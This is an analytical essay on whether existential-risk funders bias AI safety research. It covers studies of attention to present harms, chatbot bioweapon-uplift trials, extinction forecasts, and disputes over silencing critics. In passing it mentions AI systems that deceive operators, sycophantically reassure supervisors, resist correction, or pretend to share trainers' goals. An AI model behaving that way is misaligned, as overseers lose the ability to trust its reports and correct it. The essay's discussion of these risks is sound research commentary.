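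The links between safety and ethics research also run through few people. The best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and that share fell to zero once the 100 best-connected authors were removed. Roytburg and Miller call this extreme fragility. But with the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the share was still 53%, and it also fell to zero after the same removal. Most of the fragility therefore comes from AI research having a few very prolific collaborators, whatever they work on.

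Distance between two fields is poor evidence that one has taken people from the other. Cryptographers and botanists rarely write papers together, but that doesn't suggest cryptography is taking researchers from botany. Separate communities may compete less, because they apply to different funders and hire different students. A better test, using the same data, would follow individual authors from year to year. If many ethics researchers moved to safety as the grants grew, and few moved the other way, the critics would have evidence that ethics was losing talent. This test would still miss students who might have chosen ethics but never published in it.

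### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Researchers have tested the claim about attention more directly than any other part of the objection. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about a paper by academic ethicists, accuses technology leaders of "monopolizing global discourse" with predictions of catastrophe. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responds to a public statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic and the war in Ukraine were already under way in 2023. It also argues that if the signatories thought current AI systems might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once.

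That is a fair challenge to people who signed the statement and carried on as before. It is a weaker objection to funding research early, since a problem that is ten years away may take ten years to solve. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the *Nature* editorial by asking how bad it would be to be wrong about existential risk. They think even a modest chance of enormous harm deserves attention. Price co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not neutral. Their reply also doesn't settle whether existential-risk research crowds out work on present harms, since a danger can deserve attention and still take it from something else.

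*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not weaken their concern about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

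The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, because each participant read a few headlines and answered questions online. More importantly, although people can worry about two things at once, newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, all on present harms, and concern about extinction persuades it to hold two on that subject. Present harms lose two hearings if the committee keeps its total at ten, but none if it adds two to its calendar.

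Loi and colleagues see a direct channel of influence in an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The senators' programme gives only limited support to the claim that present harms lost attention as a result. Of the nine forums they held in late 2023, one was about long-term risk and doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Extinction risk got a place on the agenda that it might not have had otherwise, but it did not dominate. It is harder to know what the senators discussed in private or remembered afterwards.

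### What counts as AI safety

How "AI safety" is defined can affect funding and careers. A university that opens an "AI safety" centre, for example, must decide whether to include someone who studies errors in medical software. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They say it could also mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

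To find out what safety researchers study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones. Of the 2,783 candidates, 383 met their criteria, and they sorted these by the type of risk each addressed. The most common of the eight types was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails because some of its training images have the wrong labels. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes papers on AI systems that resist correction and the few that discuss existential risk directly.

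Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude from their review that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, like that for aircraft and medicines. Their method somewhat favours this conclusion. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians use "robust" to describe methods that cope with noisy data. They also left out online forums and most preprints and company reports, where much of the work on existential risk appears. The review is strong evidence that many people were doing AI safety without thinking about extinction, but it does not show what existential-risk funders were paying for or how the field has changed since 2023.

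Donors have a practical reason to prefer a narrow meaning of "safety". If the word covers every improvement in reliability, researchers can collect safety grants for work that a company would have paid for anyway. FLI and NSF both tried to exclude such projects. A funder can do this without redefining "safety" for everyone. FLI's doctoral fellowship specifies AI "existential safety", so a student who works on medical errors can see that the award is not for her and still call her own work safety.

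The meaning given to "AI safety" has the most serious consequences when a public body adopts it. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias researchers lost a possible ally. But the government presented the change as a turn towards national security and crime, so donors who fear extinction should not get all the blame.

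### Research that serves both purposes

Supporters of AI safety often reply that the conflict is exaggerated, because the same technical work can help with present and future dangers. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *TIME* article, Brauner and Chan argue that addressing current problems could also help prevent extinction.

Interpretability research may help address both existential risks and present harms. A method for finding out why a model gave an answer could expose a plan to deceive its operators, or reveal that a hiring tool marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. Roytburg and Miller recommend using such methods for audits of this kind. Research on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, may also serve both purposes. A flattering chatbot can encourage someone's bad medical decision today, and a more powerful system might one day falsely reassure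 its supervisors.

But a donor who pays only for work with both uses will leave out harms that have little to do with extinction. Loi and colleagues, for example, care about the people who label data for AI companies and the towns that house data centres, and interpretability research helps neither.

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five large AI companies and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for terms related to risks that arise once a system is in use, including misinformation, medical and financial uses, persuasion and copyright. With credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions, these areas accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Five papers dealt with copyright, and 22 with persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour. None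 of the 22 dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, so the true shares are probably higher. Even so, the reply that safety work addresses both existential risk and present harms looks weak for copyright and companion chatbots. It is only partly convincing for sycophancy, which is clearly relevant to both but was still the subject of few papers.

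Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that treats the model itself as the source of danger. They did not measure what the researchers believed or who had funded them, so the study cannot separate the two causes. The small difference between companies and universities suggests another explanation, which they also discuss. Outsiders can rarely see companies' records of how people use their products, so even a university team with a generous grant would find it hard to study chatbot addiction.

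The gaps also show that the donors' usual defence, that they fund neglected subjects, is incomplete. Companion chatbots were a severely neglected research topic, so a funder looking only for neglect should have been interested. Existential-risk funders also require a subject to bear on extinction, and most present harms do not. That is a legitimate choice for a private donor, but it leaves research on most present harms for others to fund.

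Bo and colleagues describe a recent rise in large experiments with human participants, including several from 2025 and 2026 on emotional reliance on AI and on sycophancy. These appeared while Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety was growing fast, which would be surprising if research on present harms and existential risk drew on one fixed pool of money.

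## Whether funded studies find what the funder expects

Donors who pay for research on existential risk mostly believe that the risk is high. If their grantees keep reaching the same conclusion, the donors may be right, or their funding may have biased the findings. This can happen without anyone inventing data, because researchers make many defensible choices in every study, and a slight bias in each can add up to a large one.

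The choice of comparison group can change what readers conclude from a study. Suppose a researcher asks 100 beginners to plan something dangerous with a chatbot's help, and 70 of them find the information they need. She gives another 100 beginners only a search engine, and 65 of them succeed, so the chatbot added 5 percentage points. If she had left out the second group, she would have reported nothing false, but most readers would have overestimated how much the chatbot helped.

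The choice of question and the choice of what to measure can both affect a study's findings before it begins. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research on causes of cancer other than smoking. Similarly, a chatbot may improve beginners' scores on a written test without improving their work in a laboratory, and a researcher who expects danger may settle for the written test.

Publication can add to the bias. If 20 teams test a chatbot that makes no difference, on average one of them will get a statistically significant result by chance, and that team will have the most exciting paper to submit. Staff make all these choices, so a selection effect in hiring can bias each choice.

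### How large the bias is in medicine

The best measurements of sponsorship bias come from drug research, where thousands of trials have tested the same kind of question. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, draws on 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

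Poor methods did not explain the difference, at least by the usual checks. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as the others, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment (blinding). But their conclusions matched their own results less often.

A company can test its drug against a weak rival, and a reviewer using a checklist of methods may miss this. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Big pharma funding biases drug trials in favour of a sponsor's product* (2017) mentions study design, the framing of questions and selective reporting as common ways for sponsors to influence research, although Cochrane found no difference in selective reporting between company-funded and other studies. Some of the gap in results between these studies may be innocent, because a company will usually pay for a large trial only if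 it expects the drug to work.

Reviews of other people's research can favor the funder much more strongly. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published a study of 106 reviews on the health effects of passive smoking. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% (10 of 75) of the reviews by other authors. Three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

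A ratio of seven to one is far larger than any in the drug trials. Whoever writes a review decides which studies to include and how much weight to give each, which leaves more room for bias. Existential-risk funders pay for many reviews, forecasts and policy papers, so the passive-smoking study is an uncomfortable comparison. But both benchmarks come from industries with a product to protect, so we can't use them to estimate how large the bias is when the funder is a worried philanthropist.

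### The papers on chatbots and biological weapons

Research on whether chatbots help people make biological weapons is a good test of whether these funders get the results they expect. Open Philanthropy was worried about both AI and engineered pandemics, researchers can study the question with experiments, and the answer affects whether governments let companies release "open" models that anyone can download and modify.

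The blogger 1a3orn examined the early evidence in *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023). The starting point was a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn followed every citation in it that bore on biological risk, and asked whether the cited work showed two things:

- that a language model, the technology behind a chatbot, gives people information they could not easily get elsewhere
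- that missing information is a large part of what stops people from making such weapons

None of the sources showed either. Several offered only speculation, and some of their authors said so. Anthropic reported worrying results from more than 150 hours of expert testing but did not publish the data. 1a3orn considered this the best evidence in the set, even though outsiders could not check it.

The only experiment in the set that tested the danger directly was a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. It had no comparison group using a search engine. Other policy papers cited it too, which made one weak experiment look like a body of evidence. A later experiment with an openly released model also lacked a comparison group. One of its authors conceded in reply that a group limited to Google would have made the study more rigorous,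 and said the team had considered including one but decided against it.

1a3orn then looked up who had funded the authors. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity group where two authors of the classroom study worked. It had also given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and $77,000 to the author of another cited paper. 1a3orn suggested that either Open Philanthropy had sincerely wanted to know the answer and failed to notice that the experiments could not provide it, or it had wanted research good enough for a footnote in a policy paper and had got it.

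The criticism of the papers is convincing, and several people who worked in AI safety accepted much of it. The case against the funder is weaker. A grant to an organisation doesn't show that the funder chose an experiment or its design. 1a3orn's essay also doesn't examine similar papers by researchers without Open Philanthropy's money, so it can't show that the grantees left out controls more often.

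The comments on *Propaganda or Science* contain some evidence about how the lean arose. One commenter, who had worked for 18 months at a research group funded by Open Philanthropy, could recall only one project that the funder had asked for, and thought researchers were drawn to whatever the AI safety community found interesting. The commenter also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which employed a researcher 1a3orn had cited for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. One employee's memory is weak evidence, but it fits a selection effect better than instructions from the donor.

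A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded his work, said that people in biosecurity often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish. That danger may justify secrecy, but he acknowledged that if someone misreads secret evidence, outsiders cannot correct the mistake. 1a3orn answered that organisations asking for new laws on the basis of secret evidence should pay trusted opponents to examine their reasoning.

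Some effective altruists took the complaint about the funder seriously. In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (2023), a discussion of the essay on their forum, one commenter noted that both of 1a3orn's explanations would count against the movement supporting Open Philanthropy.

### RAND adds a comparison group

1a3orn's criticism does not apply to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the RAND Corporation. In the study, 12 teams of three researchers played the part of attackers. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

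Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 on biological and operational feasibility. The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. This makes sense for an attack that fails if either half of the plan fails.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. According to AI CERTs, a training company, plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated information already online.

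The study was small and could have missed a sizeable effect. Only four teams worked without a language model, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills probably mattered much more than access to a model. They tested models from summer 2023 and did not estimate how far those models were from being useful.

RAND's publicity shows how timing can affect what the public hears. In October 2023, an interim report described worrying answers from chatbots before RAND had finished its comparison, and the *Guardian* reported that chatbots could help plan attacks. The final result came three months later. Someone posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. That person had used the movement's newsletter to share earlier claims about the danger, and thought it important to "boost this negative result".

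It is unclear who paid for the study, but Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND covered AI and biosecurity, so it was funding RAND's work on both subjects at about the time of the research. The study is therefore a plausible case of a grantee publishing a result its donor did not expect.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Written plans may be a poor guide to what people can do in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with very little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

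Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was how many participants completed three core tasks. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The trial's planners had expected 40% with the models and 19% without. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed in a companion study had predicted 27% and 12%. The planners and the survey respondents both expected language models to roughly double the success rate, and both greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed.

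Too few people finished for the main result to show much about the size of any effect. Two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in another analysis, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value under the statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners succeed at a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 14% would succeed with a language model, but the interval allows for anything from 7% to 26%.

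Someone who wanted to calm or frighten the public could do so with the same accurate figures:

| Result | A reassuring account | An alarming account |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% finished the core tasks with language models and 6.6% without | The models did not help | The trial was too small to rule out a doubling |
| The estimate for a typical task is 1.42 times, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 | There may be no benefit, and a very large one is unlikely | The models probably raise success by about 40% |
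| The language-model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps | More progress did not mean more people finished | More of them might have finished with extra time |
| The models dated from mid-2025 | Real products also had safety filters | Newer models are more capable |

In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, when the researchers included everyone who had started the trial. This difference was not statistically significant. The result easiest to present as alarming in a press release is the larger gap among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% against 63% (p = 0.025). The researchers tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests. A common adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125.

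Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which could reassure people. The ratings are good evidence about beginners in 2025 but not about trained biologists, who can tell when a model's answer is wrong.

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the models did not substantially increase completion but came with a modest benefit. That summary seems right. The trial is good evidence against claims that mid-2025 chatbots could turn beginners into capable virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects or later models.

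The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum represents AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Sentinel Bio is a philanthropic fund concerned with biological risks, and the Packard Foundation is a large general foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The researchers say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

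Two funders thus had a say in whether the results were published, which is a weakness, but their interests differed. AI companies benefit if their products look safe, while a fund that fights biological threats has a stronger case for its work if the products look dangerous. The small measured benefit probably suited the companies' interests better than the fund's, so the trial is hard to use as evidence for or against sponsorship bias.

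The studies look better designed than the ones 1a3orn reviewed in 2023. RAND added a comparison group, and Hong's team added random assignment of individuals, blind assessment and physical work. As the designs improved, the evidence that chatbots were already a serious danger did not get much stronger, even though chatbots had become far more capable. That suggests the early papers leaned towards alarm, but it doesn't show that their funder was the cause.

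### Forecasts of extinction

Researchers cannot determine the likelihood of human extinction by experiment, so they ask people to estimate it. The estimates depend heavily on who is asked, which makes forecasting a useful second test of whether funding leads researchers to the conclusions the funder expects.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly on political and economic events a few months or years ahead. The experts included specialists in AI, biological threats and nuclear war. Participants made forecasts, debated in teams and revised their answers over several months.

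The median answers, published in 2023, were far apart:

| Human extinction by 2100 from | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The row for any cause uses estimates from all the experts, and the other rows use estimates from specialists in each subject. For engineered pathogens, the specialists' estimate was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Months of debate did little to close the gaps.

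These results were unwelcome to anyone who hoped careful outsiders would confirm the specialists' fears, but they still justified a good deal of research. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. An estimate of one in a billion would have been a harder test of the funder's willingness to see unfavorable results published.

The superforecasters are not necessarily right, either. They are skilled at predicting events that occur often enough to provide feedback, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI performance, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists had given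 them 24.6%. Across all the questions that could be checked, neither group was clearly more accurate. Participants with better short-term records did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

The institute has also published alarming forecasts. In a 2025 study, the median biosecurity expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and one model had reached that level by the time the study appeared. Hong's trial is a reason for some caution about the higher figure, because AI that scored well on such a test gave beginners little practical help.

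### Why specialists might estimate too high

One explanation for the gap is that specialists know more. Another is a selection effect, in which people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make studying that risk their career, and funders who agree with them are more likely to pay for their work. About 42% of the tournament's experts said they had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

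A later project by the institute did little to resolve the disagreement. It paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to spend about eight weeks reading, talking and looking for the reasons they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

If two months of paid argument barely changes people's opinions, a grant probably doesn't change many either. But grants can still shift the average opinion in a field by changing who works in it. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 80 put it at 0.1%, for an average of about 4%. If a funder pays equal numbers from each side, 16 worried researchers and 16 sceptics, to work on the subject full time, the average among the funded researchers is about 10%, even though all of them are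 honest and none has changed their opinion.

Some of this selection would occur without any donor, because few people spend their lives studying a danger they consider negligible. To measure how much a funder adds, an investigator would need the risk estimates of both rejected and successful applicants.

The philosopher David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, believes existential risk is lower than effective altruists think. In *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, he says effective altruism moved from causes with strong evidence, such as global health, to ones with weaker evidence. He gives credit to the argument that the future could be very large, but he thinks the movement also inherited its interest in the far future from transhumanists, who hope to transform humanity through technology. He says these ideas spread partly because of who was already in the community.

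Thorstad describes a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable", in which people place the greatest risk where claims are hardest to check. In *The Precipice* (2020), for example, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million for asteroids, which astronomers can count. He puts it at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI, where he has to rely much more on judgement. The pattern should make readers suspicious, but it doesn't prove exaggeration, because new technologies may be both more dangerous than asteroids and harder to study.

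Much of Thorstad's academic work is about a separate question, how much good reducing the risk would do. His paper "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" argues that longtermists overstate the benefit. For example, it says they assume enormous future populations, although demographers expect numbers to level off or fall. It also says they assume that removing one danger would make humanity safe, although others would remain.

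The remaining mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the risk over all of history. Pierson and Gibert cite a standard longtermist claim about cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the average extinction risk per century has to stay below about two in a million, which no grant made today could plausibly guarantee.

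Thorstad's "High Risk, Low Reward" contains a more surprising result. Suppose that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that each century humanity survives has a value of v. On average, surviving the present century is then worth v/r, because a lower risk means a longer future. If a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving it rises by f × r. So:

benefit = (f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

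In this model, a higher estimate of the risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, because the risk cancels out. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the benefit is half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one percentage point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the benefit is again half a century.

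Longtermists can reply that the risk will not stay constant. If humanity survives a dangerous century and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, it can expect to last another 1,000 centuries. Halving a 20% risk now would then add 100 centuries in expectation, compared with half a century if the risk stayed constant. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis, and Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for it. The disagreement matters less to donors who care mainly about people alive today, since they do not need a vast future to justify preventing a pandemic. Thorstad himself praises effective altruists for warning about pandemics before COVID-19.

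### What the unwelcome results prove

Defenders of the funders can point to a fair number of publications that went against the funders' views. The forecasting institute published the superforecasters' low estimates. Thorstad began his critical work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had money from Open Philanthropy. His contract there required him to spend half his time on longtermism, and he used that time to write papers against it. Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest gave prizes to several entries that argued the risk was lower, including "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", which is about AI systems that only pretend to share their trainers' goals.

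In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn accused Open Philanthropy of funding research that would "always" give the same result. These cases refute that strongest version of the charge. Some grantees got different results and published them under their own names, which would be strange if the donor were suppressing bad news.

The cases don't rule out bias. Defenders remember the unwelcome results because they are striking, and nobody has counted the welcome ones or the studies that never appeared. Even a complete count might not help much, because biased research can still produce many unwelcome results. Suppose that independent researchers find the danger to be serious in half of their studies, and that funded researchers favor their donor's view to the same degree as in Cochrane's comparison of drug trials. Then roughly 64% of the funded studies would find serious danger, and the other 36% would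 still disappoint the donor.

Reliably detecting a bias of that size would take about 200 funded studies and 200 independent ones, all on similar questions. Only a handful of controlled studies exist on chatbots and biological weapons. A bias as large as the one in the passive-smoking reviews would be visible in a much smaller sample, but the published exceptions make a bias that large unlikely in the work these funders support.

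## Whether dependence on a funder silences critics

Grantees of existential-risk funders have published some unwelcome results, but nobody can count the criticisms that researchers withheld for fear of losing money, because a dropped paper leaves no evidence. The best-known evidence about these funders therefore comes from two critics who published their criticism anyway and then described the experience.

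### The "Democratising Risk" dispute

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. They argued that research on human extinction had grown up around an unusual set of moral beliefs, which they called the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total amount of well-being, so adding happy people counts as an improvement.

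These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Under that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. They cited a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

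They accepted that an unpopular view might be correct, but they objected to a whole field relying on one such view while giving advice that affects everybody. They wanted researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of how bad extinction would be, and they wanted the public to have a larger say in policy. They also listed the field's main donors, nearly all of them technology millionaires and billionaires. Open Philanthropy alone had given more than $14 million to the institute where Cremer worked.

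On the day the paper came out, Cremer (2021), in the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, described how colleagues had received it. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, which was in its 28th version, and the authors had chosen about half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. Many reviewers disagreed politely and improved the argument, but others did not:

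| What the authors reported | Whose conduct it concerns |
|---|---|
| Some people tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders | Colleagues |
| Senior scholars warned privately that criticising leading figures could cost them grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy | Colleagues, predicting what funders would do |
| Some readers accused them of poor scholarship and bad intentions | Colleagues |
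| They lost friends, collaborators and mentors | Colleagues |
| A handful of donors and their advisers dictate how the field develops | Funders |

Only the last claim is about what funders did, and it concerns their dominance of the field. Cremer described no case in which a funder warned the authors or turned down a grant because of the paper. She wrote that they did not know whether the senior scholars' fears were justified.

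Several grant-makers replied in the comments. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, said he was keen to fund critical work and asked for proposals. The head of EA Funds, a smaller funder, made a similar offer. A representative of Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted trouble had not spoken for the organisation, and that discouraging such work could do real harm.

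Aaron Gertler, who was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy, thought the fears made little sense. The Future of Humanity Institute employed dozens of researchers and had received a steady flow of grants, so he found it inconceivable that one paper would end the funding. He could not find CSER in Open Philanthropy's grants database, which would mean it had no grant to lose. This is a good argument about the two institutions, but it is less reassuring for a junior researcher on a short contract, who may need one particular person's support to get the next job.

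Cremer largely agreed with Gertler about the funder. She and Kemp had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found their reasons unconvincing, and her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested it would not retaliate. She was concerned that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and grants had believed it would, and had acted on that belief.

Other people supported parts of her account. One commenter had heard the same warning about funding several times, from different people in the movement. Another wrote anonymously because open disagreement would "probably destroy" their chances of a job or grant. Cremer's former adviser at Oxford vouched for her sincerity but had no first-hand knowledge of her exchanges with the reviewers. The authors did not name the people who had tried to stop the paper, so readers don't have their side.

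Émile Torres, who later wrote the TESCREAL paper with Gebru, had worked on an early draft of Cremer and Kemp's paper. Many effective altruists already regarded Torres as an enemy, and some commenters suspected that this had affected the paper's reception. Cremer replied that the people she had described didn't know Torres had been involved. She and Kemp had ended the collaboration mainly because they wanted a different tone and content, though they had also expected Torres's name to prejudice readers.

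Cremer and Kemp (2024) published the paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a book edited by researchers at CSER. This counts against the idea that the field can shut out its critics completely. But a commenter had pointed out in 2021 that a published paper is poor evidence that nobody is being silenced, because censored papers never appear.

### Threats and fears

Researchers can keep quiet because a funder threatens them or because they wrongly expect a threat. The result may be the same, but an investigator would need different evidence to establish each cause.

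Evidence of a threat would be an email, a witness or a grant decision that changed after a critical paper. If a funder never put its threats in writing, an investigator could compare how often it renewed critics' grants with how often it renewed those of similar researchers who had published no criticism. No such evidence has emerged against Open Philanthropy in the case of "Democratising Risk".

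Evidence about whether researchers are afraid to criticize a funder has to come from the researchers themselves. Public assurances from funders can't disprove that fear, partly because a funder that punished critics would give the same assurances. They also don't stop a department head from discouraging a critical paper as a precaution.

A dispute in American medical research suggests that fear can have large effects even when nobody loses funding. In 2003 the US House of Representatives narrowly rejected a proposal to cancel several National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants for research on sexual behaviour. A campaign group then drew up a list of well over a hundred other scientists whose work it disliked. NIH defended the research and kept paying for it. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the scientists involved. About half said they now left controversial words out of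 their grant proposals, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Roughly a tenth said the episode had made them more determined to finish and publicise their work.

These scientists had better reason to be afraid than Cremer's colleagues did, because politicians had publicly attacked their grants. Kempner also had no comparison group of scientists who had escaped such attention. But her survey shows that research can become more cautious even when a funder supports its grantees.

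### When a funder may stop paying

In the replies to "Democratising Risk", a commenter called Rubi agreed that a field is in terrible shape if people who criticise its main ideas lose their funding. But Rubi thought people who keep making bad arguments could reasonably lose theirs, and said funders had a responsibility not to spread harmful mistakes. Rubi considered the paper poorly argued but nowhere near bad enough to justify cutting anyone's funding.

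Another commenter, Guy, replied that funders shouldn't make grants depend on agreement with their views. Someone objected that a Christian charity can surely prefer Christians, and an animal rights charity can prefer people who care about animals. A third person tried to reconcile the two positions by saying that a funder can choose the subject but should then judge researchers by the rigour of their work, not their conclusions.

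This compromise works well for a charity that funds, say, vaccine research, because a disappointing trial doesn't make the disease less important. It is harder to apply to existential risk. A study that finds the danger from AI to be tiny also implies that the funder chose the wrong subject. The researcher has done the work the grant paid for, but the funder has less reason to pay for more.

Judgments of quality are also hard to separate from disagreement, as the argument over the paper showed. Cremer and Kemp had questioned "differential technological development", the idea that society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Rubi complained that they had ignored the most obvious arguments in its favour. Cremer and Kemp replied that they had only pointed out a lack of peer-reviewed evidence, and that nobody expected the field's better-known papers to answer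 every objection. A grant-maker who already believed in differential technological development would probably have found the paper incomplete, while a sceptic might have thought it was being held to a stricter standard than the better-known papers.

Peer reviewers have the same difficulty. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. Reviewers tended to rate the methods more highly if the results supported their own theory than if the results contradicted it. Since the procedure was the same, its quality can't explain the difference. The reviewers may well have thought they were judging the methods fairly.

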